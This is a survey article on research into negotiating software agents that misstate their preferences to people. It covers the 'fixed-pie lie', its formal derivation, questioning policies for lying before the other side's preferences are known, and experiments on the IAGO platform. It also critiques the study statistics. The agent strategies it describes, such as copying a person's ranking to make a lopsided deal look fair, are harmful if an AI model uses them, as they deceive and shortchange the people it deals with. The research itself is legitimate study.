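# Negotiating agents that misrepresent their preferences to people

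## What it means to misrepresent a preference in a negotiation

Human-agent negotiation is bargaining between a person and a software agent, a program that makes and answers offers for itself or on someone else's behalf. Researchers in computer science and psychology built such agents before large language models existed, partly to teach people to negotiate and partly because bargaining with a human is a hard test of a machine's social skills. Some of these agents lied by claiming to want goods they had little use for, or to have better alternatives than they did.

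It is hard to establish whether lying helped an agent, because an agent can also get a better outcome than a person by keeping quiet while the person talks, or by asking for a lot and refusing to concede. To separate these causes, researchers need a bargaining task in which everyone's true preferences are recorded.

### Dividing four goods

The usual task is multi-issue bargaining, in which two parties divide several goods that each may value differently. Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016), in *The Misrepresentation Game*, call it a de facto standard for teaching and research on negotiation. Each party normally knows its own values but not the other side's, and its score is usually the total worth, to it, of the goods it receives.

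*Grumpy & Pinocchio* (Mell and Gratch, 2017) used the example below in an experiment with online participants. There are five units of each good.

| Good | Points per unit to the person | Points per unit to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments of spices | 4 | 1 |
| Shipments of bananas | 3 | 2 |
| Bars of gold | 2 | 3 |
| Bars of iron | 1 | 4 |

The two sides have ten minutes to reach a deal. If they don't, each gets 4 points. This fallback is each side's BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), and it sets that side's walk-away value, the worst outcome it would still accept. Each side knows its own fallback but not the other's.

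Either side would score 50 by taking everything. If they split each good as evenly as whole units allow, with the person taking two spices, three bananas, three gold and two iron and the agent taking the rest, each has 25 points. Both can do better by swapping. If the agent gives the person a shipment of spices for a bar of iron, each side loses 1 point and gains 4. Swapping a shipment of bananas for a bar of gold gains each side 1 point. Five one-for-one swaps of this sort leave the person with all the spices and bananas and the agent with all the gold and iron, for 35 points each.

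The joint value, which is the sum of what the two shares are truly worth to their owners, is then 70, the highest possible given the table. If all the goods are handed out, the joint value is lowest when each side gets the two goods it cares least about. Each share is then worth 15 points to its owner, for a joint value of 30.

To find the good deal, each side has to learn something about how the other values the goods. A person who knows only that the agent ranks the four goods in some order faces 24 possible rankings. "I like iron more than bananas" cuts these to 12, and "I like iron best" cuts them to 6. Preference statements like these let the two sides find the swaps. Mell and Gratch discuss two old problems named by the psychologist Harold Kelley. The dilemma of honesty is that each side benefits from keeping true information about itself secret but must reveal some of it to reach a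 good deal. The dilemma of trust is that each side must judge whether what it hears is true.

Walk-away values also matter because preferences alone do not determine which deal the two sides reach. A person with no other options gets 4 points if the clock runs out, so they do better to accept only two shipments of spices, which are worth 8 points to them and would leave the agent with 48. Many other deals lie between that one and its mirror image.

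### Lies, bluffs and silences

A false preference statement is the simplest kind of misrepresentation. The agent in the table says "I like spices best", even though a unit of spices is worth less to it than a unit of anything else. If the person believes this, they will think both sides are competing for spices. The agent can then appear to make a sacrifice by giving up spices, so it seems fair for it to ask for something in return.

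An agent gives a false walk-away value when it lies about what it would get without a deal, for example by saying "I get 30 points if we don't agree" when it would get 4. This does not reveal which goods the agent wants. If this lie works, it does so by making most possible deals look unacceptable to the agent. Gratch and colleagues give the example of a car buyer who falsely claims that the last dealer made a much better offer, and they note that feigning power in this way often leaves the other party feeling abused. A lie about preferences need not have this effect, because the victim may think the split was even.

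An agent withholds a preference when it declines to reveal it but says nothing false, as in "I'd rather not say which one I want most." The person may be annoyed, and the two may miss trades that would help them both, but the person at least knows that information is missing.

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) uses "lying by omission" to mean failing to correct a belief that one knows to be mistaken. Suppose the person says "I suppose you want the spices as much as I do", and the agent, which wants them less, moves on without correcting this. The agent has said nothing false, but the person now holds a false belief and has no warning of it. Studies differ in whether they count this as deception. Because an open refusal to answer is different from a convenient silence, a study that reports a single figure for "withholding" should specify which it covers.

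An agent can also mislead with a true statement. Asked whether it likes iron best, the agent replies "I like gold a lot more than spices." This is true, since it values gold at 3 points and spices at 1, but a person who takes the reply as an answer will wrongly conclude that gold is its favourite. Rogers and colleagues call this paltering, the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. Their main example is a land buyer who secretly plans a commercial development and, when the seller asks about it, says that the firm has only ever built housing. Laypeople seem to grasp the category easily. In a pilot with 100 online participants, the average person correctly sorted 7.9 of nine examples into paltering, false statement and omission.

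A false statement of intention, whether a threat or a promise, misstates what the speaker will do. For example, an agent might say "Give me all the iron or I'll let the clock run out" when its program would accept a smaller share in the last minute. Croson, Boles and Murnighan, in *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, reserve the word "bluffing" for threats and promises that the negotiator will not carry out. Other writers also speak of bluffing about a walk-away value, and the two are easy to confuse because both make the speaker sound ready to leave. But an agent can threaten to walk out while telling the truth about its walk-away value of 4 points. The claim about that value is true or false when the agent makes it, whereas the threat is empty only if the agent would have stayed.

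An agent can drive a hard bargain without misrepresenting its preferences. If it says "I want all the iron, all the gold and two of the bananas, and I won't take less" and means it, it has not lied. If the person gives in, the agent gets 39 points and the person 29, which gives the agent 4 points more than the 35 that each side got from the five swaps.

### Why one kind of lie is easy to believe

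The fixed-pie bias is the mistaken assumption that the other side wants exactly what you want, so that one side's gain must be the other's loss. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that most negotiators enter expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Their companion paper, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, reports the same assumption in numerical estimates, rating scales and negotiators' think-aloud comments, so it is unlikely to result from one way of asking the question.

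The fixed-pie bias weakened in many negotiators as they bargained. Thompson and Hastie report in *Social perception in negotiation* that most of this learning happened within the first few minutes, and that negotiators who learned early earned more than those who learned late. The bias was also weaker in larger groups than in pairs across the three studies in *The “Fixed” Pie Perception and Strategy in Dyadic versus Multiparty Negotiations*. Research on agents that bargain with people mostly uses pairs, where the bias is probably strong.

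In the four-good table, a person with this bias initially believes that the agent wants spices most. The true statement "I like iron best" contradicts that belief and leads to the swaps, while the lie "I like spices best" confirms it. Gratch and colleagues argue that people will be predisposed to believe lies that fit the bias, and they used this to build the fixed-pie lie, a strategy in which the agent claims the other party's preferences as its own. The timing probably helps the liar too. If people normally correct their mistake in the opening minutes by hearing what the other side wants, a lie told then replaces the information that would have corrected it.

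Sometimes both parties want the same outcome on an issue, such as the same starting date for a job, and fail to notice. Thompson and Hastie treat this as a separate error from assuming that the whole pie is fixed, and found the two unrelated. *Mythical Fixed Pie* (2017), a teaching article, describes a simulation by Thompson with eight issues, on two of which the parties had identical preferences. For at least one of those two issues, 39% of pairs failed to agree on the outcome they both preferred. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments documenting how common such missed agreements are.

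### How often people do it to each other

A negotiator who notices a shared interest before the other side does can exploit it. Suppose an employer and a recruit both want a June start but disagree about pay. The recruit says June would be difficult, lets the employer talk them into it, and gets a higher salary in return for accepting the date they wanted anyway.

O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, looked for this tactic in a laboratory simulation between people. Their study is a natural human baseline for the agents that came later. In 28% of their negotiations, participants pretended that their interests were opposed on an issue where both sides wanted the same outcome. They did so more often when they had individualistic motives, and less often when both parties had realised that they wanted the same thing. Some stated a false preference outright,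 while others misled by omission, concealing that they wanted the same outcome when the other person offered it.

Negotiators who used the tactic tended to get favourable outcomes, but how far the tactic caused them is less clear, because participants chose whether to mislead. The best predictor of a good outcome was how much a negotiator aspired to get, ahead of how accurately they read the other side. Ambitious people may both lie more and push harder, and pushing harder could account for some of their profit. Schweitzer and colleagues (2005), in *Conflict Frames and the Use of Deception*, point out that earlier work, including O'Connor and Carnevale's, generally recorded only whether deception occurred, not how large it was. Under that measure, claiming a walk-away value of 6 points when the true value is 4 would count the same as claiming 30.

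The 28% figure does not apply directly to the four-good table either. There, each side wants more of everything, so no good is a shared-interest issue in O'Connor and Carnevale's sense. The agent can instead misstate how much it values one good relative to another. In both cases the liar gets a concession for giving up something of little or no value to it, but the lie exploits a different error in the listener.

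### What it takes to measure the gain

An agent that lies may also bargain more ambitiously, so a study of lying should compare it with an honest agent that is otherwise the same. The honest agent should open with the same demand, concede at the same rate and send as many messages. A silent agent is not an adequate control, because any difference in results could come from the silence. Showing that the lying agent outscored the person is not enough either, because it might have outscored them by even more if it had told the truth.

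Honest controls are hard to run with people because participants don't always follow instructions. In Study 4B, Rogers and colleagues had pairs bargain over a piece of land by live chat. They told some buyers to palter about their plans for the land and others to answer accurately. Only 51% of the buyers in the honest condition did as instructed; 20% paltered anyway and 6% lied. A scripted agent would follow the instructions every time, which is a good reason to study the question with software, even for researchers mainly interested in people.

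(Francesca Gino, whose data in other papers have come under challenge, is a co-author of this work. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who handled the data, has three of her four co-authors stating that she was not involved in collecting the data for this experiment or for the face-to-face one described below. The fourth says he does not know.)

The bargaining also has to be live. Asking people to imagine a negotiation and rate the other side can show how they judge a lie, but not how they would respond to it, such as by asking a follow-up question, making a counteroffer or lying back. Participants also need something at stake, even if it is small, because people with nothing to lose can freely accept a poor deal or storm out. In the face-to-face experiment (Study 2), 80 students played the seller against a trained buyer working for the researchers. They earned a bonus of 50 cents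 for every million dollars of the price above $38 million. Sellers who heard the truth about the buyer's plans would accept $53.6 million on average, compared with $45.2 million for those who heard a lie and $46.5 million for those who heard a palter. The price was the midpoint between the seller's figure and the buyer's $60 million, so hearing a lie instead of the truth cost a seller about $2.10 of the bonus on average.

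In that design, however, the buyer always wrote down $60 million, the top of the range, so the deception had almost no chance of preventing a deal. In the live chat, it could. Among pairs who reached a deal, buyers told to palter made 16% more profit than buyers told to be honest. But 15% of pairs in the paltering condition failed to agree, against 2% in the honest condition, and the advantage disappeared once Rogers and colleagues counted those failures ($10.6 million against $10.5 million).

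The same calculation works for the four-good table. Suppose an honest agent always reaches a deal worth 35 points, while a lying agent gets 40 points when it reaches a deal and 4 when it doesn't. The lying agent loses its advantage once 5 in 36 of its negotiations fail, or about 14%.

Failed deals need their own count, and each side's points need to be recorded separately. If the agent gains 4 points from a lie, the person might have lost 4 points or 15, and the agent's score would be the same either way. A drop in joint value would show that points had been lost, but not which side lost them.

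The person's opinion of the agent is another outcome, and it depends on when it is measured. In the face-to-face experiment, sellers rated their trust in the buyer on a seven-point scale immediately after bargaining. Those who had heard a lie trusted the buyer about as much as those who had heard the truth (4.8 against 4.7). After the researchers revealed the buyer's real plans, trust fell by 2.2 points among the sellers who had heard the lie and by 1.9 among those who had heard the palter, who also became much less willing to deal with the same buyer again. A good rating for a lying agent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the person had discovered the lie.

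## The misrepresentation game: a theory of the best lie, tested in 2016

People resent a lie once they discover it, so a liar who may have to bargain again does best with a lie that leaves the other side content. To find that lie, Gratch and colleagues started from O'Connor and Carnevale's observation that people sometimes feign conflict over interests they share with the other side. They then asked how a purely self-interested agent should misstate its preferences to a typical person, and named this problem the misrepresentation game.

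In the opening example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. Each piece of fruit is worth 5 dollars to him. To her, each apple is worth 10 dollars and the oranges are worth nothing. If both tell the truth, she takes two apples and he takes the rest, which gives each of them 20 dollars' worth. If she instead says that she likes all the fruit equally, he thinks she values it as he does, at 30 dollars in total, so 15 dollars each seems fair. She then offers him the three oranges, which are worth the 15 dollars he expects, and keeps the three apples, which are worth 30 dollars to her.

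Her lie cost him 5 dollars and earned her 10, so the joint value rose from 40 to 45. The honest deal kept the shares equal by giving him an apple worth twice as much to her. So a lie about preferences doesn't always waste value, although it does on the four-good table.

The liar has two jobs in this game. One is to learn the other side's preferences without revealing its own. The other is to find a false set of preferences that earns it as much as possible while the other side still believes that the deal is fair and efficient. (A deal is efficient if no other division would help one side without hurting the other.)

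### The problem in symbols

Suppose there are $N$ goods, with $L_i$ units of good $i$. A unit is truly worth $a_i$ to the agent and $b_i$ to the person, and the agent claims that it is worth $\bar{a}_i$. The agent receives $x_i$ units and the person receives $y_i$. The agent picks the false values $\bar{a}_i$ that solve

$$\max_{\bar{a}} \; \sum_i a_i x_i$$

where the division itself comes from a second problem:

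$$\max_{x,\,y} \; \sum_i \bar{a}_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \bar{a}_i x_i \le \sum_i b_i y_i, \quad x_i + y_i \le L_i, \quad x_i, y_i \ge 0$$

The second problem is the negotiation as the person sees it. The agent gets as much as it can, measured by its claimed values, without getting more than the person does, measured by theirs. The agent's true values are used only in the first problem, to find the claim that leads to the division it actually prefers.

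Gratch and colleagues restrict the values in two ways. First, they are additive, so a second bar of gold is worth as much as the first, and no good is worth more in combination with another. Second, they are ranks, so with four goods, each side gives 4 points to its favourite and 3, 2 and 1 to the others in order. The agent can therefore lie about the order of its preferences but not their strength. Without some such limit, it could claim that each good was worth almost nothing to it and that it therefore needed nearly all of them.

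The theory also assumes that the person wants payoffs as equal as possible, tells the truth about their preferences, and reveals them only to someone who offers similar information in return. After some questions and answers, the agent makes one final offer. The person accepts it if it looks fair given what the agent has said, and otherwise rejects it, which leaves both sides with nothing.

Some of these assumptions are more realistic than others. Many laboratory experiments have found that people share honest information more than a purely rational account predicts, but professionals may be warier. According to Gratch and colleagues, the American Bar Association's code forbids lawyers to misrepresent facts knowingly, but does not count statements about price or value in a negotiation as facts, because some puffing is expected. The single final offer also helps the liar, because the person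 cannot make a counteroffer that might expose the lie. In *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, Nazari and Gratch, two of the original paper's three authors, soon described the assumptions as restrictive and turned to recordings of people bargaining face to face.

### Why the best lie is to copy the other side

When every good has the same number of units, the agent's best lie is the fixed-pie lie, in which it claims to rank the goods exactly as the person does. Gratch and colleagues credit the proof to a technical report by Nguyen and Gratch.

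When the goods can be divided as finely as one likes, splitting every good in half gives each side exactly half of its own total value, whatever the two sides want. A deal that looks fair and efficient must be at least that good for the person, so no lie about rankings can leave the person with less than half of what all the goods are worth to them.

Copying the person's ranking reduces the person's share to exactly half. It also lets the agent choose among all the divisions that give the person half, because when both sides seem to want the same things, no swap appears to benefit both, and every such division looks efficient. The agent can pick the one worth most to it by its true values, and no other lie gives it a better result.

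In *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) had already proved a closely related result about Adjusted Winner, a method for dividing goods between two parties in disputes such as divorces. Each party tells a mediator how much it values each good. The mediator first gives each good to whoever claims to value it more, then transfers goods or parts of goods until the two shares have equal claimed value. If one party is truthful, the other can do almost as well as possible by reporting nearly the same values as the truthful party.

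The copy has to be slightly off because identical claims would tie on every good, and the mediator's tie-breaking rule would decide who got each one. By changing the numbers a little, the liar can steer its favourite goods to itself. The truthful party still gets at least half by their own values, and could gain almost nothing by changing their report. This proof covers any positive values with equal totals, so copying is an advantage even when values are not treated as ranks. But the advantage depends on a mediator who applies the formula to whatever the parties claim, whereas an agent bargaining with a person has to get that person to believe its claims.

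The condition about equal quantities also matters. In a negotiation over ten shipments of spices and one bar of iron, both sides might value each shipment at 2 points and the iron at 1. All the goods together are then worth 21 points to each side, and an honest agent can expect about half of that. Copying the person's ranking would gain the agent nothing, because that is already its true ranking. If it instead claims that the iron is worth 2 points and each shipment 1, its claimed total is only 12, and an equal split gives it the iron and six shipments. Each side appears to get 8 points, but the agent's share is really worth 13. Here the best lie is to claim to prefer the scarce good. Gratch and colleagues suggest that the fixed-pie lie works in a wider range of tasks than the proof covers. That may be true, but it doesn't work in this simple case.

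The researchers computed how often the lie benefits the liar when its conditions hold, using all 14,400 possible pairs of rankings of five goods (each side can rank them in 120 ways). They did this once for goods that can be divided in any proportion and once for goods that can't be divided.

Lying never earned the agent less than honesty. With divisible goods, it earned the agent more in all but the 120 of 14,400 pairs of rankings where both sides truly had the same ranking, and the person always got 7.5 of a possible 15 points. With indivisible objects, lying sometimes gained the agent nothing, and the person sometimes got more than 7.5 points, but never more than the agent.

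The gain is large when the two rankings are exact opposites. With five divisible goods, the rule gives each side 10.5 points when the agent is honest, but 12.75 to the agent and 7.5 to the person when it lies. These calculations assume that the agent knows the person's ranking from the start and that the person believes whatever it claims. They don't test whether real people would accept the deal.

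### The lie on the four-good table

The table Mell and Gratch used has equal quantities and ranked values, so it fits the theory except for its fallback of 4 points. The negotiation described next is hypothetical, and its scores are calculated by applying the fixed-pie lie to the table.

The agent reverses its true order of preference and claims to share the person's, which ranks spices first, then bananas, gold and iron. If the person believes this, both sides seem to assign the same values to the goods, which total 50 points for each side, so 25 points each seems fair. The agent then offers to give up all five shipments of spices, supposedly its favourite, and two shipments of bananas. It would keep three shipments of bananas and all the gold and iron.

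This gives the person 26 points. The agent gets only 24 by the values it has claimed, so it seems to have accepted the slightly worse half. Its share is really worth 6 points in bananas, 15 in gold and 20 in iron, or 41 in total.

An honest negotiation would give each side 35 points, so the agent gains 6 points by lying and the person loses 9. The whole difference comes from three shipments of bananas that go to the agent instead of the person. Each is worth 3 points to the person and 2 to the agent, so the joint value falls from 70 to 67.

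Any split into exactly 25 and 25 by the agent's claimed values would give it a true score of at most 40. Giving the person one point more still seems fair to them and raises the agent's true score to 41. Strictly, though, the second problem in the formula selects an even split, because it requires the agent to get as much as it can by its claimed values.

A smaller lie earns much less. Suppose the agent claims to like spices best but otherwise keeps to its true order of iron, gold and bananas. The person would expect to keep all the bananas, and the closest option to an equal split also gives them four shipments of spices. The agent gets the gold, the iron and one shipment of spices, which it hardly wants.

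| What the agent claims | Agent's true score | Person's score | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its true ranking | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Spices best, then its true order | 36 | 31 | 67 |
| The person's ranking | 41 | 26 | 67 |

Both lies reduce joint value by 3 points, but the full lie moves 5 more points from the person to the agent. With the smaller lie, the person can still see that the two sides differ over bananas and iron, and so expects to profit from trading one for the other. If the agent copies the person's whole ranking, the person can't see any of these trades.

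### Lying before the preferences are known

An agent rarely knows at the start what the person wants, so it has to ask. If people share information only in return for information, the agent also has to say something about itself after each answer. This is a problem for a lying agent, because the best lie depends on answers the agent has not yet heard.

Gratch and colleagues illustrate the questioning with one pear, one banana and one apple. The agent's true order is pear, banana, apple, worth 3, 2 and 1 points. The person has said that they prefer apples to bananas, which leaves three of the six possible rankings:

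1. apple, banana, pear
2. apple, pear, banana
3. pear, apple, banana

If the person holds ranking 1, the agent should claim the same ranking, offer the apple and keep the other two. Each side then seems to get 3 points, but the agent really gets 5. In Nishi and Fukuta's *A Preliminary Implementation of Simulator for Misrepresentation Game with Ambiguous Preferences*, which uses a melon instead of the pear, the honest deal for this case gives the person the apple and half the banana, for 4 points each. The agent's offer also works for ranking 2, but under ranking 3 it would look unfair and the person would refuse it.

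The agent chooses its questions by minimax regret, a method Gratch and colleagues took from Lu and Boutilier's work on voting. Regret is what the agent would lose by acting on the wrong guess. At each step the agent asks the question that most reduces the largest possible regret, and it stops when that regret is small enough.

Here the agent should ask about apples and pears. If the person prefers apples, their ranking must be 1 or 2, and the agent can offer the apple without knowing which. If they prefer pears, their ranking must be 3. Asking about bananas and pears could be a waste, because the answer "pears" would leave both 2 and 3 possible.

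Gratch and colleagues compared three policies for what the agent should say in return. An agent using the fixed-pie lie claims to share each preference the person states. If the person prefers apples to oranges, the agent says it does too. An agent using "max-max regret" gives whatever reply helps the person least. If asked whether it likes A more than B, it might answer that it likes C more than D. An honest agent volunteers the true statement that helps the person most.

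Gratch and colleagues present max-max regret as a way to misrepresent preferences, but also describe it as an attempt to be honest while giving away as little as possible. That makes it closer to withholding or paltering than to an outright lie. It also has a practical advantage, because an agent that has not yet said anything false can still return to honest bargaining.

Lying too early can backfire on the agent. Suppose it says that it likes apples best when it likes them least, and then learns that the person also likes them least. The person will gladly let it have the apples, so the agent must either accept fruit it doesn't want or take back what it said. The agent can avoid the simplest form of this mistake by waiting for the person to state a preference before claiming to share it, but each such claim still limits what the agent can claim later.

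In the simulation, each policy bargained over five goods against a truthful program whose ranking was the exact opposite of the agent's. The program accepted only offers that looked fair given what the agent had told it. The agent asked between one and ten questions before making its offer, and ten are enough to determine the full order of the five goods.

Both dishonest policies did better than honesty when the agent asked only a few questions, and the fixed-pie lie did best once the agent knew the whole ranking. In between, honesty sometimes earned the most. Gratch and colleagues attribute the weakness of max-max regret to its early statements, made when the agent knows too little to judge which lies will be valuable and can accidentally rule out a good one. They therefore advise anyone who plans to lie to ask many questions and stay vague before inventing preferences that make a favourable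 deal look fair.

Exactly opposed rankings also give a liar an unusually good opportunity. Honesty sometimes won even with such rankings, so the finding that lying never hurts holds only for an agent that already knows the person's preferences. Lying is harder still when a third party joins the negotiation. Nishi and Fukuta ran 100 simulated negotiations over five goods in which a lying agent copied one of two truthful opponents. The lie worked once, but only two of the runs reached any agreement. The study had no honest agent for comparison, so the failures may be due largely to the bargaining procedure.

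### Seventy-five people and a basket of fruit

Gratch and colleagues then tested whether people would find the lie convincing. They recruited 75 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read a dialogue about dividing a basket of fruit, imagined being one of the negotiators, and saw the other negotiator's offer. Participants said whether they would accept the offer, and rated its fairness, their satisfaction and the other negotiator's honesty on five-point scales.

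The offer was the same in all three conditions. With the fixed-pie lie, the other party claimed to share the participant's preferences, so the offer looked like half of the total. In the honest condition, the other party stated its true preferences, which showed that the participant could get a better deal. In the third condition, the other party asked questions but revealed nothing about itself.

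| What the other party said | Accepted the offer | Fairness (1–5) | Satisfaction (1–5) | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-pie lie | 88% | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Honest preferences | 58% | 2.81 | 3.12 | 3.04 |
| No information | 56% | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.19 |

The participants were clearly judging more than the fruit they would receive, since that never changed. When the offer looked like an even split, 88% would accept it, but it became much less attractive when they could see how much the other party was keeping. The differences in acceptance and fairness reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, but those in satisfaction did not (p = 0.065 against honesty and 0.091 against no information). Satisfaction is therefore the weaker result, though Gratch and colleagues introduce the study as showing that people are more satisfied with a deal from a liar.

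Participants' trust in the honest party and in the liar hardly differed, but nobody told them that one of the parties had lied.

The third condition is harder to explain, because the offer looked less fair than it did after the lie. If people assume that the other side wants what they want, silence should leave that assumption in place and the offer should look just as fair. The fixed-pie bias may have been too weak to work without a statement to support it. Gratch and colleagues prefer another explanation, that people dislike answering questions and getting nothing back. That would fit the lower fairness ratings, but one might then expect trust to fall too, and it was very slightly higher than in the other conditions.

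Some of the reported statistics are inconsistent. The acceptance tests fit groups of 26, 26 and 27 people, which makes 79 participants instead of 75. The paper reports t(25) = 3.00 for the difference in fairness ratings between the lie and honesty, but comparing two separate groups of 26 should give about 50 degrees of freedom (the number in brackets). A value of 25 would fit 26 people who each gave both ratings. The standard deviation of 0.33 for fairness after the lie is impossible, because whole-number ratings that average 3.73 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.44.

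These problems probably don't overturn the main result. Readers can check the acceptance figures from the percentages and group sizes, and a standard exact test comparing 23 acceptances out of 26 for the lie with 15 out of 26 for honesty gives the reported p-value of 0.027. If the fairness ratings in every group had the same standard deviation as those in the no-information group (1.18), a test for separate groups would give a t of about 2.8 for the lie against honesty, which is still significant, and about 2.1 for the lie against no information, which is borderline.

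The study's design limits its conclusions more than the statistics do. Participants only imagined the bargaining. USC's press release, *These Machines Want to Make You a Deal* (2016), instead describes 75 people negotiating with a computer that pretended to want all the fruit and then grudgingly accepted an even split. It attributes the worse deals they accepted to the computer's expressions of disappointment. The paper describes no live exchange for these participants, and the three conditions differed only in the statements about preferences.

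A more serious problem is that the honest party made a greedy offer. It told the participant that there was a better deal for them and then proposed to keep most of the benefit. An honest negotiator who wanted an agreement would more likely have proposed the fair deal, but no condition tested this. The experiment therefore shows that hiding greed makes a greedy offer easier to accept, but not whether lying earns more than honest bargaining.

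The four-good table shows roughly how much the missing condition matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people there accepted offers at the same rates as in the experiment. A lying agent that proposed the 41–26 split would average about 36.6 points, counting 4 for each refusal. An honest agent that made the same proposal would average about 25.5, but one that proposed 35 each and always got agreement would average 35. The lying agent's advantage would therefore be about 11 points over the first honest agent but less than 2 over the second. In a group of 26 people, two more refusals would have eliminated the smaller advantage.

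A person in a live negotiation could also test the agent's claims. Gratch and colleagues point out that someone who hears the fixed-pie lie can propose the same division with the shares swapped, which should suit an honest agent equally well but would be a poor deal for a lying one. In *Effect of Misrepresentation over Human-Agent Repeated Negotiations*, 吉岡 and 藤田 (2021) had people bargain repeatedly with live agents. The fixed-pie lie brought no statistically significant gain, and people rated the lying agents as more deceptive than the honest one.

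## Live bargaining on the IAGO platform: withholding and lying compared

In the 2016 fruit-basket experiment, participants read a completed dialogue and judged a single offer. People in a live negotiation can also ask questions, refuse, and make offers of their own. Mell and Gratch built IAGO (Interactive Arbitration Guide Online), a web platform that allows all of this. Researchers have since used it for competitions between agents that bargain with people. *Decoding Negotiation Dynamics*, by Jahan and Mell, uses it to examine how sharing a webcam, or being told that the opponent is a human or an AI, affects deception.

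### Partial offers, menu messages and a clock

On IAGO, either side can propose a division of all the goods or only some of them. A person using the four-good table could offer to take two shipments of spices, give the agent two bars of iron and leave the rest for later. Either side can back out of an accepted partial offer without a penalty, and the negotiation ends only when both formally accept a division of all the goods.

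The person talks to the agent by picking sentences from a menu. Sentences about preferences can express five relations: liking one good more than another, less than another or equally, and liking a good best or least. Each relation can be a statement ("I like the bars of iron more than the shipments of bananas") or a question ("Do you like the shipments of spices best?"), which makes ten types of message. The menu also has general remarks, such as asking the agent to make an offer.

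A menu makes lies easier to study, because the program can compare every preference statement with the speaker's true values without anyone having to interpret free text. It also limits how people can challenge a lying agent. A person who notices that the agent claims to love spices but keeps asking for iron can't type out that objection.

The person and the agent can also send each other emoticons, and the agent can change the face in its portrait. IAGO does not detect what the person feels. An agent's designer can make the agent look angry or pleased at any time, for any reason.

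The experiments described here all used the ten-minute clock and the 4-point fallback.

The designer writes the agent as a set of policies, which are rules for reacting to events such as a message, an offer or a long silence. Separate policies cover offers, wording and emotional expressions. A researcher can therefore easily build an honest control by changing what the agent says about its preferences without changing what it will accept. The negotiations still vary, because the agent reacts to what the person does.

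### Four agents that never lied

In Mell and Gratch's study, 196 Mechanical Turk participants each bargained with one of four agents over the four-good table. The agents differed in tone and in how freely they disclosed their preferences.

| | Free disclosure | Strategic disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Nice tone | Pinocchio | Merlin |
| Nasty tone | Grumpy | Rumple |

The experiment tested withholding and tone, and had no lying condition. None of the four agents lied, and all of them treated whatever the person said as true. Despite its name, Pinocchio, the friendly agent that answered questions, always told the truth. Participants didn't see the agents' names, because every agent introduced itself as an artificial intelligence called Brad.

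The difference between free and strategic disclosure was also fairly narrow. If a person asked "Do you like bars of iron best?" before revealing anything, Pinocchio answered and Merlin refused. But once the person named their own favourite, both agents immediately and truthfully named theirs. Because a strategic agent withheld information openly, and only until the person went first, its effects may differ from those of an agent that never answers or one that silently lets a mistake stand.

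The nasty agents were curt and sometimes sarcastic. When they rejected an offer, they said "That's not fair", while the nice agents apologised first. They showed anger at poor offers, while the nice agents showed sadness. But both kinds followed the same rules about offers, so the nasty agents did not demand more. An agent accepted an offer if the agent gained something and the person's gain, as far as the agent could tell, exceeded its own by less than 4 points. It applied the same test to the whole division so far.

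Participants had a small stake in the result. Each point earned them one ticket in a lottery for $10 bonuses.

### What refusing to answer cost

Joint value was lower with the strategic agents than with the free ones (F(1,194) = 5.887, p = .016, d = 0.352). Here d is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, and 0.352 is a fairly small effect. Both the person (d = 0.375) and the agent (d = 0.314) scored lower.

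More of the negotiations with strategic agents ran out of time (p = .014), and each timeout left the two sides with 8 points between them. Mell and Gratch suggest these timeouts explain the loss. They don't report joint value separately for the pairs who reached a deal, so withholding may have made some of those deals worse too.

The best deal on this table is worth 70 points in total, and a failed negotiation can waste 62 of them. The fixed-pie lie would waste only 3 points per negotiation if people always believed it. An agent whose refusals caused five extra failures in every hundred negotiations would therefore waste about as much as an agent that lied successfully every time.

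The strategic agents probably didn't lose points because they didn't know the person's preferences. Until the person said otherwise, each agent assumed that the person had whichever ranking was best for the agent. That assumption was correct here because the person's ranking was the exact reverse of the agent's, so even an agent that had learned nothing about the person could propose good swaps.

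The person was in a worse position because a strategic agent would do nothing to correct any fixed-pie bias they started with until they disclosed something. The agents also made an offer only after rejecting one from the person or when the person asked for one, so a person who spent several minutes trying to get an answer could use up much of the available time without seeing a proposal.

People sent the strategic agents more messages overall (d = 0.517), more preference statements (d = 0.434) and more emotional expressions. Some of this follows from the design, since a person had to disclose a preference to get one back, but people also sent more messages of other kinds (p = .027). Withholding therefore drew out information, but the agent had little use for it in this task. The same information could have been more useful in a task where the agent's starting guess was wrong.

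Withholding had no significant effect on which side scored higher, but tone did. The nasty agents had a larger average lead over people than the nice agents did (p = .017), and Pinocchio was the only agent that trailed people on average. Mell and Gratch connect the nasty agents' larger lead with earlier findings that aggressive behaviour can intimidate people into making concessions.

The advantage came from a minority of the negotiations. Across all four agents, the agent outscored the person 30 times and the person outscored the agent 26 times. The other 140 of the 196 negotiations, including the failures, were ties. Mell and Gratch also conclude that Rumple, the nasty strategic agent, increased joint value and took most of it, but they report no test of this, and it is hard to reconcile with the overall loss for strategic agents. The advantage is better supported, and it did not require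 lying about preferences or demanding more.

### The fixed-pie lie in live play

In *Fixed-pie Lie in Action* (2017), Nazari, Lucas and Gratch gave an IAGO agent the fixed-pie lie. Gratch and colleagues had derived the lie for a simpler negotiation that ended in one take-it-or-leave-it offer. On IAGO, people could question the agent, reject its proposals and lie to it.

The task was also new. It involved four bars of each of four metals, and the two sides agreed on the value of two of the metals.

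| Good | Points per bar to the person | Points per bar to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 4 | 1 |
| Silver | 3 | 3 |
| Copper | 2 | 2 |
| Iron | 1 | 4 |

The two sides reach the highest joint value, 52 points, when the person gets all the gold and the agent gets all the iron. How they divide the silver and copper doesn't change the total. If they split both equally, each side gets 26 points.

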